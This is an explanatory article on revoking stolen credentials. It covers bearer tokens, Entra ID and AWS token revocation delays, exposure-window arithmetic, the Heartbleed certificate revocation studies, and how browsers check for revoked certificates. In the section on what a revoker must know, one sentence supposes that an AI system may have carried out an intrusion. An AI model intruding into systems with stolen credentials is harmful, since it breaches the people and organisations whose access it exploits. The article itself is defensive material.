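# Revoking stolen credentials, certificates and API keys without knowing who holds them

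## What does revoking a credential do, and what must the revoker know?

Revoking a credential means making it invalid before it expires, so that systems that accepted it now refuse it. A credential is anything a system accepts as proof that a request is authorised, such as a password, a key, a token, or a certificate with its private key. Similarly, when a customer reports a missing card, the bank cancels it without first finding out who has it, and the card stops working for the customer too.

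An online service has no direct way to identify who sends it a request. It receives a string of characters or a digital signature, checks it against its own records or a known public key, and allows the request if the check succeeds. A thief with a copy of the string looks exactly like the owner. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), part of a widely used standard for giving programs limited access to accounts, defines a bearer token as one that anyone who has it can use in any way that any other holder can. Most passwords and keys work the same way, and any credential that works for whoever presents it is called a "bearer credential".

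The service cannot tell the credential's owner from the thief, so revoking the credential blocks both. The owner then proves their identity some other way and gets a replacement, which a thief with only the old credential cannot do. Revocation affects only later requests, so the thief keeps any data they have already copied.

### Kinds of credential

| Credential | What it is | Who can revoke it | What the thief loses |
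|---|---|---|---|
| Password | A secret that a user types and a service verifies | The service, or the user by changing it | New logins; sessions already open may continue |
| API key | A long-lived secret string that a program sends to use a service | The issuing service, often at the account owner's request | All requests that depend on the key |
| Access token | A short-lived credential for requests | The issuer, if the systems that accept the token check back or receive a notice | Requests to those systems; elsewhere, only when the token expires |
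| Refresh token | A longer-lived credential that a program exchanges for new access tokens | The issuer | The supply of new access tokens |
| Login session | A token in the browser that keeps a user logged in | The application that issued it | Access to that application through that session |
| Certificate | A signed statement by a certificate authority that a public key belongs to a named party, such as a website | The certificate authority, usually at the owner's request | The ability to pose as that party to anyone who checks for revocation |
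| Signing key | The secret with which an issuer makes tokens or certificates | The issuer, by withdrawing the matching public key | The ability to make new valid credentials, and the use of those already made |

Many of these credentials can be used to obtain others. A password opens a session, and a refresh token yields a series of access tokens. Revoking the original credential does not necessarily revoke those obtained with it. Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, require services that follow their standard to support revocation of refresh tokens, but only recommend it for access tokens. They warn that if a service does not support revoking access tokens, those tokens keep working after the refresh token is revoked.

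Disabling an account centrally can leave a thief logged in to an application run by another organisation. Many companies use an identity provider, a service that logs users in to many other services. A user who logs in to an application through Entra ID, Microsoft's identity provider, receives one session token from Entra ID and another from the application. According to Microsoft, Entra ID cannot directly revoke the application's token. The application might never send the user back to Entra ID while its own token remains valid.

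A website sends its certificate to every visitor, so a thief has to steal the private key instead. Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues (2014), in *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, describe how an outsider who learns the private key can produce the owner's signatures and so impersonate the site. The certificate authority responds by adding the certificate's serial number to a public list, which browsers and other programs download periodically, often at intervals of hours or days.

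Signing keys are the most dangerous to lose, because whoever holds one can make new tokens that pass every check. The issuer has no record of these tokens to cancel one by one, so it has to withdraw the key itself. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a draft for US federal agencies and their cloud suppliers, describes the usual method. The issuer removes the key from its published list, and systems that rely on the list stop recognising signatures made with it. Honest users' tokens signed with that key also fail.

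### Looked-up and self-contained tokens

How quickly revocation takes effect depends mostly on how the accepting system checks a token. Lodderstedt and colleagues distinguish two designs. In one, the token is only a reference to a record that the issuer keeps, and the accepting system asks the issuer about it each time someone presents it. The issuer can mark the record as cancelled, and the next request fails. (In a large system some servers may learn of the change slightly later than others.)

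The other design stores the permissions and expiry time in the token itself. According to *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)*, by the security firm ERNW (2026), a server verifies the issuer's signature with the issuer's public key, then reads these details from the signed contents. Because the server never contacts the issuer, it cannot detect a revocation, and the token remains usable until it expires. In Entra ID, the last access token can keep working for up to 90 minutes after an administrator acts.

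Despite this, self-contained tokens are popular because they scale. Checking every request with the issuer takes time and makes every service dependent on a central server. Galluzzo and Regenscheid treat the choice as trading some security for speed and reach, and note that central lookup is rarely practical between separate organisations. They recommend that access tokens generally last no more than one hour, which limits the damage without any lookup. Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes and found that they made its services less reliable without eliminating the risk.

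Microsoft's alternative is to keep the self-contained token and add a channel through which Entra ID notifies the accepting service when, for example, an administrator disables an account or revokes a user's refresh tokens. The service then refuses tokens it would otherwise still accept. ERNW found that 33 of the 740 Microsoft services whose tokens it could read, about 4.5 per cent, supported this channel, and that other companies had no public interface for connecting their own services. In its tests, SharePoint Online and Teams mostly cut off access within 10 to 40 seconds, while Exchange Online, the email service, often took up to five minutes. These times are only rough indications, because ERNW made just three measurements for each combination of service and event, but they are well within the 15 minutes that Microsoft gives as a possible delay.

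Temporary credentials from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, remain valid until they expire and cannot be revoked, according to AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials*. But AWS checks a credential's permissions every time someone uses it, so an administrator can remove all of them while the credential itself remains valid. Another AWS page, *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*, describes the same credentials as revocable, provided that the administrator also changes the permissions. The two pages therefore conflict in wording but give the same practical advice.

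### Revocation, rotation, expiry and restriction

The AWS case shows why it helps to keep four measures apart, since people often use "revoke" for all of them.

Revoking a credential ends its validity before the expiry date set by its issuer. Expiry happens automatically, whether or not anyone has noticed a theft, but somebody has to decide to revoke. Zhang and colleagues describe certificates as valid by default, meaning that even one whose key has leaked stays valid until it expires or someone revokes it.

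Rotation means issuing a replacement and retiring the old credential, but the second step is easy to forget. The protocols that Zhang and colleagues studied let a website obtain a new certificate without revoking the old one. The thief's key then still works with the old certificate, even though the owner has stopped using it. If the owner requests the new certificate for the same key pair, the thief's key works with that one too. For routine rotation of signing keys, Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend a period in which systems accept both the old and the new key, so that services do not break. That overlap is sensible for scheduled maintenance but wrong for a stolen key, which has to stop working at once.

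Restricting a credential leaves it valid but limits what it can do or where it can be used from. In ERNW's tests, rules that limited access to approved network addresses took effect with no measurable delay. The service that accepts the credential can check the address of each request, so it can apply such a rule without waiting for notice from the issuer. The rule can also be in place before any theft, and it may save the owner from having to replace the credential. It does not stop a thief operating from inside the permitted network.

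### What the revoker has to know

A revoker needs to know which credential is exposed and which systems accept it, but not the thief's name, motive or location. None of the following three revocation methods has a field for those details. Under the standard by Lodderstedt and colleagues, a revocation request consists of the token, an optional hint about its type, and proof that the request comes from the program to which the issuer gave the token. An entry in a certificate authority's revocation list holds a serial number, a time and a reason. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a way to end sessions that requires even less information. It denies all permissions to everyone who began a session under a given role (a named set of permissions) before a certain moment.

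The revoker does not have to be sure that a theft took place. Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that became public in 2014, could expose a server's private key without leaving a trace, so the standard advice was to assume the key had been stolen and replace the certificate.

A revoker can identify an exposed credential without attribution, which means establishing who, or which AI system, carried out an intrusion. For example, a service's logs can show that a particular API key made ten thousand unusual requests overnight. The service can cancel the key on that evidence, and the key will stop working whether the requests came from a criminal group, a careless employee or a program running unattended.

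Sometimes the revoker knows only that the leaked credential belongs to some group, and has to revoke the whole group, such as all of a user's refresh tokens, all sessions older than an hour, or all tokens signed with one key. The less the revoker knows, the more the revocation interrupts legitimate users, who have to log in again or obtain new keys.

It is often hard to know which systems accept a credential. Galluzzo and Regenscheid advise organisations to keep an inventory of their cryptographic keys that records each key's purpose, where they use and store it, and how long it should last. But one compromised login may have many access tokens across many services, and they describe cutting off all of them in a self-contained design as "extremely complicated if not technically impossible". They suggest that issuers consider two draft standards that could speed this up. One of them, IETF's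 *Global Token Revocation* (2026), was still a draft in February 2026.

### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time from the theft of a credential until every system that accepted it refuses it. When revocation is what ends the thief's access, the window has three parts:

exposure window = detection time + decision time + time to take effect

Detection time runs from the theft until someone able to act learns that the credential is exposed. Decision time is the time taken to decide to revoke it, including any debate about what else will break. The last part runs from the revocation until every system that accepted the credential rejects it, so its length depends on the slowest system.

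Suppose a thief copies a refresh token at midnight. The company's security staff notice strange activity at 6 a.m., spend two hours confirming it and getting approval, and revoke the refresh token at 8 a.m. Just before that, the thief obtained a new access token. It is self-contained and lasts one hour, the default in Entra ID, so it works until 9 a.m. The window is 6 + 2 + 1 = 9 hours. The final hour is the worst case; an access token issued at 7:30 would expire at 8:30.

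People noticing and deciding accounts for eight of the nine hours. Replacing the company's self-contained tokens with looked-up ones would shorten the window from nine hours to about eight, while halving the detection time would save three hours. Zhang and colleagues similarly point out that the security of certificates depends on steps that people take over hours or days, although computers could act in seconds.

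The result is different if the thief copies only an access token. The thief cannot renew it without a refresh token, so a one-hour token expires by 1 a.m., five hours before anyone notices the theft, and revocation has no effect. Microsoft's notification channel can prolong this kind of theft, because Entra ID may let tokens that use the channel last up to 28 hours. Microsoft argues that the longer lifetime does not weaken security, because events now end access and expiry no longer has to. ERNW disagrees, and the example supports its view for this kind of theft. With a 28-hour token and a five-minute notice, the thief keeps access until 8.05 a.m. instead of 1 a.m. If the thief has stolen a refresh token, however, the channel ends access at 8.05 a.m. instead of 9 a.m. ERNW found the longer lifetime on only 7 of the 33 services that supported the channel, so most of them did not have this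 drawback.

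## Did site owners revoke their certificates after Heartbleed?

Most site owners did not revoke their certificates. Three weeks after the flaw became public, owners had revoked fewer than 13 per cent of the certificates whose private keys it could have exposed.

Heartbleed was a bug in OpenSSL, software that many websites use to encrypt connections. It let an outsider make a server return pieces of its memory, which could have contained passwords, users' data or the private key behind the site's certificate. The bug first appeared in a version released in March 2012 and became public on 7 April 2014, so a thief who knew of it could have exploited it for two years. A theft left no trace because OpenSSL did not log the messages involved.

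Cloudflare, a company that delivers other organisations' websites, at first doubted that anyone could extract a key from the server software it used. It set up a vulnerable site and invited people to try. Netcraft, a firm that surveys websites, reports in *Revoke the time is nigh* that someone stole the key the same day.

Owners of affected sites had to assume their private keys had been stolen, so they needed to install the repaired software, obtain a new certificate for a new key, and revoke the old certificate. Outsiders normally can't tell when an organisation ought to revoke a certificate, because they don't know when it learned of a theft. Heartbleed gave every affected owner the same reason to revoke on the same day, so Zhang and colleagues used it as a natural experiment.

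### How the study worked

The security firm Rapid7 scanned the internet's main address range roughly once a week and recorded the certificate each server presented. Zhang and colleagues took 28 of these scans, from October 2013 to April 2014, and kept the valid certificates of sites among the million most popular, which came to 628,692 certificates from 166,124 domains. In early May they downloaded the certificate authorities' revocation lists to see which of these certificates had been revoked and when.

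Finding the servers that had once been vulnerable was harder, since a repaired server passes any test for the bug. The researchers looked at which optional features each server supported. Only OpenSSL and two other encryption programs had ever offered the feature in which OpenSSL had the bug. Popular web servers did not use one of the other two, and the remaining one also supported a second feature that OpenSSL lacked. A server with the first feature but not the second was almost certainly running OpenSSL in a version line that had contained the bug.

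Zhang and colleagues could still find 8,651 of the servers that another team had confirmed as vulnerable two days after the announcement, and their method identified 98.1 per cent of them. This is good evidence that the method missed few vulnerable servers, but it does not measure false alarms. The method would wrongly count a server as once vulnerable if it had gone straight from an old, safe version to the repaired one. The researchers suspected that few servers had done so, but could not say how many.

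To separate reissues caused by Heartbleed from routine ones, the researchers counted a reissue only if it came on or after 7 April, the old certificate had more than 60 days left, and the site had not already changed that certificate more than twice in the previous five months. Google replaced its main certificate about every two weeks, so none of its reissues counted. The total is therefore probably too low.

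### What owners did in three weeks

The study found 107,712 certificates that had been on a vulnerable server and had not expired by 30 April. Owners had reissued 26.7 per cent of them and revoked less than 13 per cent. They had repaired most of the servers, though, and only about a tenth of the certificates were still on a vulnerable one.

Even owners who replaced a certificate often did not revoke the old one. This was true for 60 per cent of the 36,781 reissues that Zhang and colleagues attributed to Heartbleed.

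Revocations did rise steeply, from an average of 29 a day in the sample to 1,414. A single mass revocation of 19,384 Cloudflare certificates inflates that average, so the researchers also counted the domains that revoked at least one certificate each day. By that measure the rise was up to 40-fold. The number fell on each of the three weekends that followed, and by 28 April it was approaching its old level. The share of vulnerable certificates still unrevoked *t* days after the announcement fitted this curve:

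share unrevoked = 0.830 + 0.179 × e^(−0.073*t*)

The second term halves about every nine and a half days, so the curve levels off with 83 per cent of certificates unrevoked. If the curve had held, owners would never have revoked more than about 17 per cent. After sixteen weeks they had revoked only 14 per cent.

Owners of extended-validation certificates, which authorities issue after stricter checks on the organisation behind a site, did only slightly better. They revoked faster at first, but other owners caught up within ten days. Some weeks after the announcement, they had not replaced 67 per cent of their vulnerable certificates and had not revoked about 87 per cent.

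*The Matter of Heartbleed*, a separate study by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, followed sites that were still vulnerable two days after the announcement. It therefore leaves out sites whose owners patched sooner, including all the affected sites in the top 500.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Durumeric and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Group followed | Certificates once on a vulnerable server | Sites still vulnerable after two days |
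| Replaced the certificate | 26.7% in three weeks | 10.1% in a month |
| Of those replacing, also revoked the old one | 40% | 19% |
| Of those replacing, kept the old key | 4.1% | 14% |

The last two figures for Zhang and colleagues cover all reissues that they attributed to Heartbleed. Multiplying the figures from Durumeric and colleagues shows that about 2 per cent of slow sites both replaced and revoked their certificates, although 73 per cent of the vulnerable servers in that group were patched in the same month.

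### Why the old certificate still works for a thief

Someone with the stolen key can set up a false site, or intercept a visitor's connection to the real one, and present the old certificate. The browser checks the authority's signature, the site's name and the expiry date, and all three are valid. The old certificate passes these checks even if the real site switched to a new one months ago.

*Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, by Dumitraș, lists a Yahoo login page, a Credit Suisse site and a US Senate site among those that reissued their certificates without revoking the old ones. Zhang and colleagues, including Dumitraș, calculated that a fifth of these unrevoked certificates would remain valid for two years or more, and some into 2020.

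Certificate authorities did not always stop owners from reusing the old key, which defeats the purpose of replacing the certificate. Netcraft's *Keys left unchanged in many Heartbleed replacement certificates* describes an authority that listed a certificate as revoked because its key was compromised, yet signed a replacement for the same key.

Even revoking the old certificate helped only visitors whose browsers checked for revocation, which many did not.

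### How many keys were stolen?

Zhang and colleagues found that owners had not revoked 87 per cent of the certificates they should have. An unrevoked certificate is dangerous only if someone else has its private key, so this figure measures exposure to a possible theft. Nobody knows how often anyone used a stolen key to impersonate a site.

Durumeric and colleagues searched stored traffic from four networks for attempts to exploit Heartbleed. They found none before the announcement, but the recordings covered limited periods and a very small part of the internet. The first attempt came about 21 and a half hours after the announcement. By the end of April they had seen 5,948 attempts from 692 machines, at least two-thirds of them from services that let people test sites for the bug.

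Site owners who patched within a few hours may well have had nothing stolen, but they could not have known that in April 2014. Most affected sites took longer to patch.

### Why did so few owners revoke?

Slow publication by certificate authorities probably does not explain the delays in revocation. Zhang and colleagues found that authorities had reissued over 95 per cent of their revocation lists within the previous day, so an approved request could take effect quickly. Authority staff may still have been slow to approve requests, and Durumeric and colleagues report a backlog. The weekend dips in revocations suggest that people caused the delays, whether site administrators, authority staff or both.

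Manual work explains part of the delay. To revoke a certificate, an administrator typically had to fill in a form on the certificate authority's website, give a reason and wait for someone to review it. This was a separate step from obtaining the new certificate and usually came later, when the site was already working normally again. Large numbers of certificates were revoked quickly when one organisation could decide for many sites. GlobalSign, a certificate authority, revoked 56,353 certificates in two days, mainly because Cloudflare had decided to revoke those of all its customers.

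Outside companies host a majority of the most popular websites, at least in part, according to Cangialosi, Chung and colleagues in *Measurement and Analysis of Private Key Sharing in the HTTPS Ecosystem*. These companies reacted to Heartbleed more slowly than owners who managed their own certificates, but were more thorough in the end.

Some owners also had to pay to revoke. StartCom, which issued free certificates, drew criticism for continuing to charge for revoking them after Heartbleed. Neither study measured how many owners the fee deterred. Cost is a poor explanation for reusing a key, though, since making a new one is free.

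Key reuse suggests misunderstanding, or at least habit, because administrators often sent the authority the same request file as before, which contained the old key. Zhang and colleagues also questioned a few administrators and received seven replies. Some thought they didn't need to replace or revoke anything because they had installed the patch quickly, overlooking the two years in which the bug had already existed. Others judged that the server held nothing sensitive, or that only their own staff used the certificate. Those can be reasonable decisions, so not every unrevoked certificate was a mistake. Seven replies are too few to show how common each reason was.

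Doubt about whether keys had been stolen probably mattered as well. In 2008, a flaw in the version of OpenSSL supplied with the Debian operating system made keys so predictable that an attacker could list them all, so every affected key was certainly compromised. Durumeric and colleagues found that owners patched Heartbleed faster than they had fixed the Debian flaw, but replaced their certificates more slowly. They suspect that some owners skipped replacing certificates because the risk was less certain. The events were six years apart, so other differences may also have contributed. But if the researchers are right, owners were reluctant to revoke on suspicion alone, even though suspicion is all they have to act on when a theft can't be detected.

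### Have owners improved since?

Two later studies suggest that many site owners have not. *Trust Issue(r)s*, by Cerenius, Kaller and colleagues, examined certificates that expired in March 2020 and found the opposite failure, in which owners revoked a certificate but kept using it. Internet scans found 7 per cent of the revoked certificates still in use, and the researchers estimate that the true share was at least 24 per cent. The rate was highest among certificates revoked because of a compromised key. The researchers had revocation dates for only about a tenth of the revoked certificates, and none from Let's Encrypt, by far the largest authority in their data, so the percentages may not hold for the web as a whole.

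Ferry, Valadon and colleagues (*Private Key Leaks in the Wild*, 2026) studied a clearer case, private keys that anyone could download because someone had published them by mistake on sites where programmers share code and software. They matched 42,690 leaked keys to certificates, and in September 2025 found 2,622 certificates that were still valid. Official records showed only 80 revocations, 3 of which gave key compromise as the reason. About a fifth of the certificates that could be dated had been exposed for two years or more. In more than a fifth of the cases that passed their checks, the site was already using a different certificate, so the owner had replaced the old one without revoking it, as many did after Heartbleed.

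The researchers sent more than 4,300 emails to 1,706 organisations and people, and received 54 answers. Even companies they had identified with near certainty replied only 36 per cent of the time. Owners were hard to reach partly because many certificates name a website but no organisation. For about 1,300 certificates, the researchers found no contact address.

Ferry and colleagues then turned to the certificate authorities, most of which offered to revoke the certificates directly and to block the leaked keys from future use. As proof that a key has leaked, an authority accepts the private key or a message signed with it. Anyone who finds a leaked key can supply this proof, so the authority can act even if the owner never answers, and without asking who else has a copy. The researchers submitted 2,193 certificates to nine authorities. By January 2026, a database that the Firefox browser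 uses listed 18.5 per cent of the original 2,622 as revoked. This understates the effect, because the database lists a certificate past its expiry date as expired, even if someone revoked it first.

Shorter certificate lifetimes will also partly make up for owners' failure to revoke. In 2025 the industry body that sets the rules for web certificates voted to cut their maximum lifetime in stages, to 200 days from March 2026 and 47 days from March 2029. Under the final limit, a thief could use an unrevoked certificate for weeks, whereas some of those left unrevoked after Heartbleed were valid for years. Shorter lifetimes help only if the owner makes a new key at each renewal. Ferry and colleagues found one leaked key used in 4,614 certificates issued over three years, and each renewal extended the access of any thief who had that key.

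## Do browsers reject a revoked certificate?

It depends on the browser. In 2015 no major browser reliably rejected revoked certificates, and browsers on phones did not check for revocation. In 2025 desktop Firefox checked sites against a nearly complete set of revocations, while the list Google sent to Chrome covered about 1 per cent of them.

The certificate authority revokes a website's certificate, but the visitor's browser has to refuse it. Cancelling a password is simpler, because the service that cancels it also refuses it.

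### How a browser learns of a revocation

In the oldest method, the authority publishes a list of revoked serial numbers, called a certificate revocation list (CRL). The website's certificate contains the address of the list to check, and the browser downloads that list and looks for the certificate's number. The authority does not find out which site the user is visiting, but the browser has to download the whole list to check one certificate.

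Liu, Tome and colleagues (2015), in *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web’s PKI*, downloaded 2,800 certificate revocation lists every day for six months. Half were smaller than 900 bytes, but these small lists covered few certificates. The median certificate pointed to a list of 51 kB, and the largest list was 76 MB. A certificate authority can split its list into smaller ones, but few did so in a way that reduced downloads much. GoDaddy had 322 lists, yet checking one of its certificates still meant downloading over 1 MB on average. Netcraft found an 11 MB list from the US Treasury that served only one publicly accessible certificate, and some Brazilian government lists that took two to three minutes to download.

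The Online Certificate Status Protocol, or OCSP, replaces the list with a query about one certificate. The authority's server returns a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". The answer is tiny, but the browser must wait for it before loading the page. The query also reveals to the authority which site the user is about to visit, and usually travels unencrypted, so anyone watching the network can read it. Let's Encrypt, the non-profit certificate authority, did not keep this information, but warned in *Intent to End OCSP Service* that the law could compel an authority to collect it.

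A website can spare its visitors the query by "stapling". It fetches the signed answer from the authority from time to time and sends a copy along with its certificate. The site cannot forge the answer, the visitor does not have to wait, and the authority learns nothing about the visitor. But the site's administrator has to turn stapling on. In March 2015, Liu and colleagues found that only about 3 per cent of certificates were hosted solely on servers that stapled, though they also found that checking each server only once missed some that did.

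A worse weakness of stapling is that someone who steals a key can present the revoked certificate without a staple, and the browser cannot distinguish this from an honest site that never stapled. A certificate can carry a "must-staple" instruction, which tells the browser to refuse it without a staple. Even then, a thief who saved a "good" answer just before the revocation could reuse it until it expired, up to ten days later under the rules in 2014 (Mutton, 2014, *Certificate revocation*).

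In the remaining approach, the browser's maker collects the certificate authorities' revocation lists and sends the result to every copy of the browser in advance. Google sends Chrome selected revocations, which it calls CRLSets. Mozilla sends Firefox a compressed set called CRLite, which is meant to be complete.

| Method | Delay before the browser learns | Data downloaded | Who learns which site the user visits | If the check fails |
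|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRL | Usually under a day; up to 10 days with a stored copy | 51 kB for the median certificate in 2015 | Nobody | Most browsers connect |
| OCSP | None for a new query; often days with a stored answer | Under 1 kB | The authority and anyone watching the network | Most browsers connect |
| Stapling | Up to 10 days | Under 1 kB | Nobody new | The browser connects, unless the certificate says must-staple |
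| CRLSets | One or two days for most of the revocations included | About 600 kB per set in 2025 | Nobody | Chrome still has its last set |
| CRLite | About 12 hours between updates | About 300 kB a day | Nobody | Firefox still has its last set |

### Soft-fail

Sometimes a browser sends a status query and gets no answer, because the authority's server is down or something on the network blocks the query. Most browsers then connect anyway, a policy called "soft-fail".

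A soft-fail check usually won't stop a thief from impersonating a website with a stolen key. Besides the private key, the thief needs a way to intercept the visitor's traffic, for example from the same wireless network. A thief who can do this can usually block the status query too. The browser then gets no response from the certificate authority and accepts the revoked certificate.

Browser makers still had good reasons for the policy. Mutton gives the example of a hotel that charges for internet access. The guest has to load a secure payment page before going online, but the browser cannot check that page's certificate until the guest is online. With strict checking, the guest could never pay. Strict checking would also block websites if the authority that issued their certificates had an outage, and users would probably blame the browser, since the same pages would load in one that checked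 less strictly.

Liu and colleagues favoured strict checking despite this. They argued that it would tell users about a real risk and put pressure on authorities with unreliable servers. They said authorities could prevent outages by distributing their answers through content delivery networks, companies that keep copies of files on many servers. Many authorities have since done so, but *Reliable and Decentralized Certificate Revocation via DNS* (2025) found that one such company, Akamai, served 62 per cent of all revocation responses. If every browser checked strictly, a failure at Akamai could make a large part of the web unreachable.

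Soft-fail does less harm when nobody is intercepting the traffic. Mutton mentions a certificate for a deceptive address such as paypol.com. The fraudster relies on people misreading the address and does not control their network, so the status query gets through and the browser blocks the site.

The main security advantage of CRLSets and CRLite over online queries is that a list the browser already has is harder to suppress. If a laptop downloads a list at home, the list still works on a hostile network in a café. An attacker on that network can block updates, but this helps only with certificates revoked since the last update.

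### What browsers did in 2015

In 74 scans of the internet's main address range between October 2013 and March 2015, Liu and colleagues found 5.07 million website certificates that had been valid at some point. Owners had revoked more than 8 per cent of those that had not yet expired, mostly because of Heartbleed. Before Heartbleed, the figure was just over 1 per cent.

The 8 per cent, which the paper's abstract describes as a share of certificates "served", includes certificates that servers had presented earlier in the study and since replaced. Among those that servers were still presenting, fewer than 1 per cent were revoked. One of these was on a remote-access site at Apple, so even large organisations sometimes revoked a certificate without removing it from all their servers.

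The researchers then tested how browsers behaved. They made their own root certificate, the kind that a browser trusts without further proof, and installed it in each browser. With it they signed test certificates for 244 situations, which varied in the kind of certificate, the method of revocation and whether the status server responded. They ran the tests on 30 combinations of browser and operating system. For a website's own certificate, the main results were:

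| Browser in 2015 | Did it check an ordinary certificate online? | What it did if it got no status |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome 44 | No, only extended-validation certificates | Connected |
| Firefox 40 | By OCSP only | Connected |
| Safari 6 to 8 | By CRL or OCSP | Connected |
| Internet Explorer 10 | By CRL or OCSP | Warned the user |
| Internet Explorer 11 | By CRL or OCSP | Refused |
| Browsers on iPhone, Android and Windows Phone | No | Connected |

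The Android browsers requested stapled answers but ignored them, and connected even when the answer was "revoked". The researchers thought phone makers had deliberately left out revocation checks to save data. Saving data does not explain why the browsers ignored stapled answers, which the phones had already received.

Even Internet Explorer 11 still connected when it could not get the revocation status of some intermediate certificates. One or more intermediates usually connect a website's certificate to a root that the browser trusts. They matter more than the website's own certificate because anyone who steals an intermediate's private key can issue certificates for any website.

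These differences meant that one revocation could protect some users and not others. After Heartbleed, the consulting firm Accenture replaced and revoked a certificate whose status was available only through a CRL. Mutton found that Chrome users were safe because Google had included the certificate in its CRLSet, and Internet Explorer users were safe because their browser checked the CRL itself. Firefox no longer used CRLs, so a thief with the key could have kept fooling its users until the certificate expired seven months later.

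Chrome's list, the CRLSet, was much too small to make up for the missing checks. Of the 11.5 million revocations that Liu and colleagues collected, only 0.35 per cent ever appeared in it. This figure overstates the gap, since many revocations have nothing to do with theft. StartCom, for example, made customers with free certificates revoke the old one before getting another for the same site, and one of its revocation lists had grown to 290,000 entries. But coverage was also poor for the 1,000 most popular sites, where only 41 of 392 revocations appeared.

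Google also removed some entries from the list too early. The researchers found 629 such cases, in which the median certificate still had 187 days left before it expired. Chrome would then accept these certificates again unless it checked them for revocation in some other way.

### What changed by 2026

The industry has since largely abandoned OCSP. The CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on rules for web certificates, voted in 2023 to make OCSP optional and CRLs compulsory. The change took effect in March 2024, according to the revision history in the Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*. Let's Encrypt stopped putting OCSP addresses in its certificates in May 2025 and switched the service off on 6 August (*OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, 2025).

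Stapling depends on OCSP answers, so it declined too. From May 2025, Let's Encrypt refused all requests for must-staple certificates. That month the hosting company WordPress VIP (2025) said it would stop stapling, after confirming that none of its active customers had must-staple certificates. Few site owners had ever used must-staple, even though it was the standard remedy for soft-fail.

Firefox replaced online queries with CRLite. According to the newsletter publisher Feisty Duck (2025), CRLite launched for all desktop users on 1 April 2025, with version 137. A later release note drafted by Mozilla describes extending it to Firefox for Android. However, a user reported on Mozilla's public bug tracker that current versions of Firefox were accepting revoked Let's Encrypt certificates, because the certificates no longer had OCSP addresses and CRLite did not yet appear to be blocking them.

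CRLite has to fit a very large set of revocations into a small download. In August 2025 the certificate authorities' revocation lists (CRLs) came to about 300 MB, according to Mozilla's *CRLite*. Liu and colleagues had suggested compressing such lists with a Bloom filter, a compact summary of a set that matches every certificate in the set but occasionally matches one that is not. They calculated that a 2 MB filter with a 1 per cent false-match rate could hold 1.7 million revocations, about 15 per cent of those they knew of. After each match, the browser would still need to download a CRL to rule out a mistake.

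CRLite avoids that last step. Authorities record the certificates they issue in public Certificate Transparency logs, so Mozilla can work out in advance which valid certificates the first filter would wrongly match. A second filter separates these from the revoked ones. Firefox can then check any certificate that the logs covered, without contacting anyone. It downloads a 4 MB file every 45 days and small updates in between, which together average 300 kB a day.

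Mozilla also found that OCSP queries had delayed connections by a median of 100 milliseconds. As the share of checks that used CRLite rose from zero to 80 per cent, the median time to set up a secure connection fell from 56.4 to 39.9 milliseconds. Browser makers had long considered revocation checks slow, and CRLite removes most of the delay.

According to Mozilla, which competes with Google, Chrome's CRLSets had grown to include about 35,000 of four million revocations, or roughly 1 per cent. An earlier measurement by Liu and colleagues is consistent with this. A short list could be enough if it held all the dangerous cases, but Mozilla argues that nobody can reliably pick them out, because about half of all revocations give no reason and the reasons given for the rest are often ambiguous. Ferry and colleagues' study of leaked keys supports this argument, since few of the revocations they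 found gave key compromise as the reason.

### How expiry limits the damage

Browsers enforce expiry dates far more consistently than revocations. A browser checks expiry by comparing the certificate's expiry date with its own clock, so there is no network query for an attacker to block.

The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) justified a staged cut in certificate lifetimes on the grounds that revocation is unreliable. Revocation fails if the certificate's owner, the certificate authority or the browser does not act, and the ballot's sponsors noted that certificates often go unrevoked even when everyone knows which ones are affected. Twenty-five certificate authorities voted for the cut and five abstained, while Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all voted for it.

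Suppose that revocation fails completely and a thief copies the key when a certificate with a lifetime of *L* days is *a* days old. The thief can use it for the rest of its life:

exposure = *L* − *a*

In the worst case, the theft happens on the first day and the thief has all *L* days of the certificate's life. If the theft is equally likely on any day, the thief has half of *L* on average.

| Certificates issued | Maximum lifetime and worst case | Average exposure |
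|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 199 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 50 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 23.5 days |

The limits apply only to new certificates. Stanford University IT told its users that longer-lived certificates issued before March 2026 would continue to work. A certificate issued on 14 March 2026 for the full 398 days therefore lasts until mid-April 2027. The last 100-day certificates will expire in June 2029.

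The averages in the table are somewhat too low, because careful owners replace a certificate before it expires. If an owner replaces a 47-day certificate after 30 days, the old one stays valid for another 17. A thief who copies its key at a random time during the first 30 days can use it for 32 days on average and 47 at most.

If certificates had been limited to 47 days in 2014, every certificate issued before the Heartbleed announcement would have expired by 24 May, whether or not its owner revoked it. This would have helped only owners who had also repaired the server and changed the key.

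The Forum's rules also recognise short-lived certificates, which the ballot says can last at most ten days at first and seven days later. A stolen key for a seven-day certificate is useful for three and a half days on average. A stapled OCSP answer of "good" could be valid for ten days, so a seven-day certificate can expire before an old answer would have. Owners of such certificates need software that replaces them automatically, because the site would be left without a valid certificate if replacement stopped for more than a few days.

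Revocation is still faster than waiting for expiry when someone notices the theft. If an owner discovers it on the second day of a 47-day certificate, waiting leaves visitors exposed for another 45 days. The Forum's rules require an authority to revoke within 24 hours in certain circumstances, and Firefox updates its list every 12 hours. Most Firefox users could therefore be safe within about two days, including time for the authority to publish the revocation and Mozilla to collect it.

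### What revoking a website's certificate does not stop

Revoking a website's certificate stops a thief from impersonating the site to visitors whose browsers have received notice of the revocation. It does not remove an intruder's existing access to the site's servers, because that access does not depend on the certificate.

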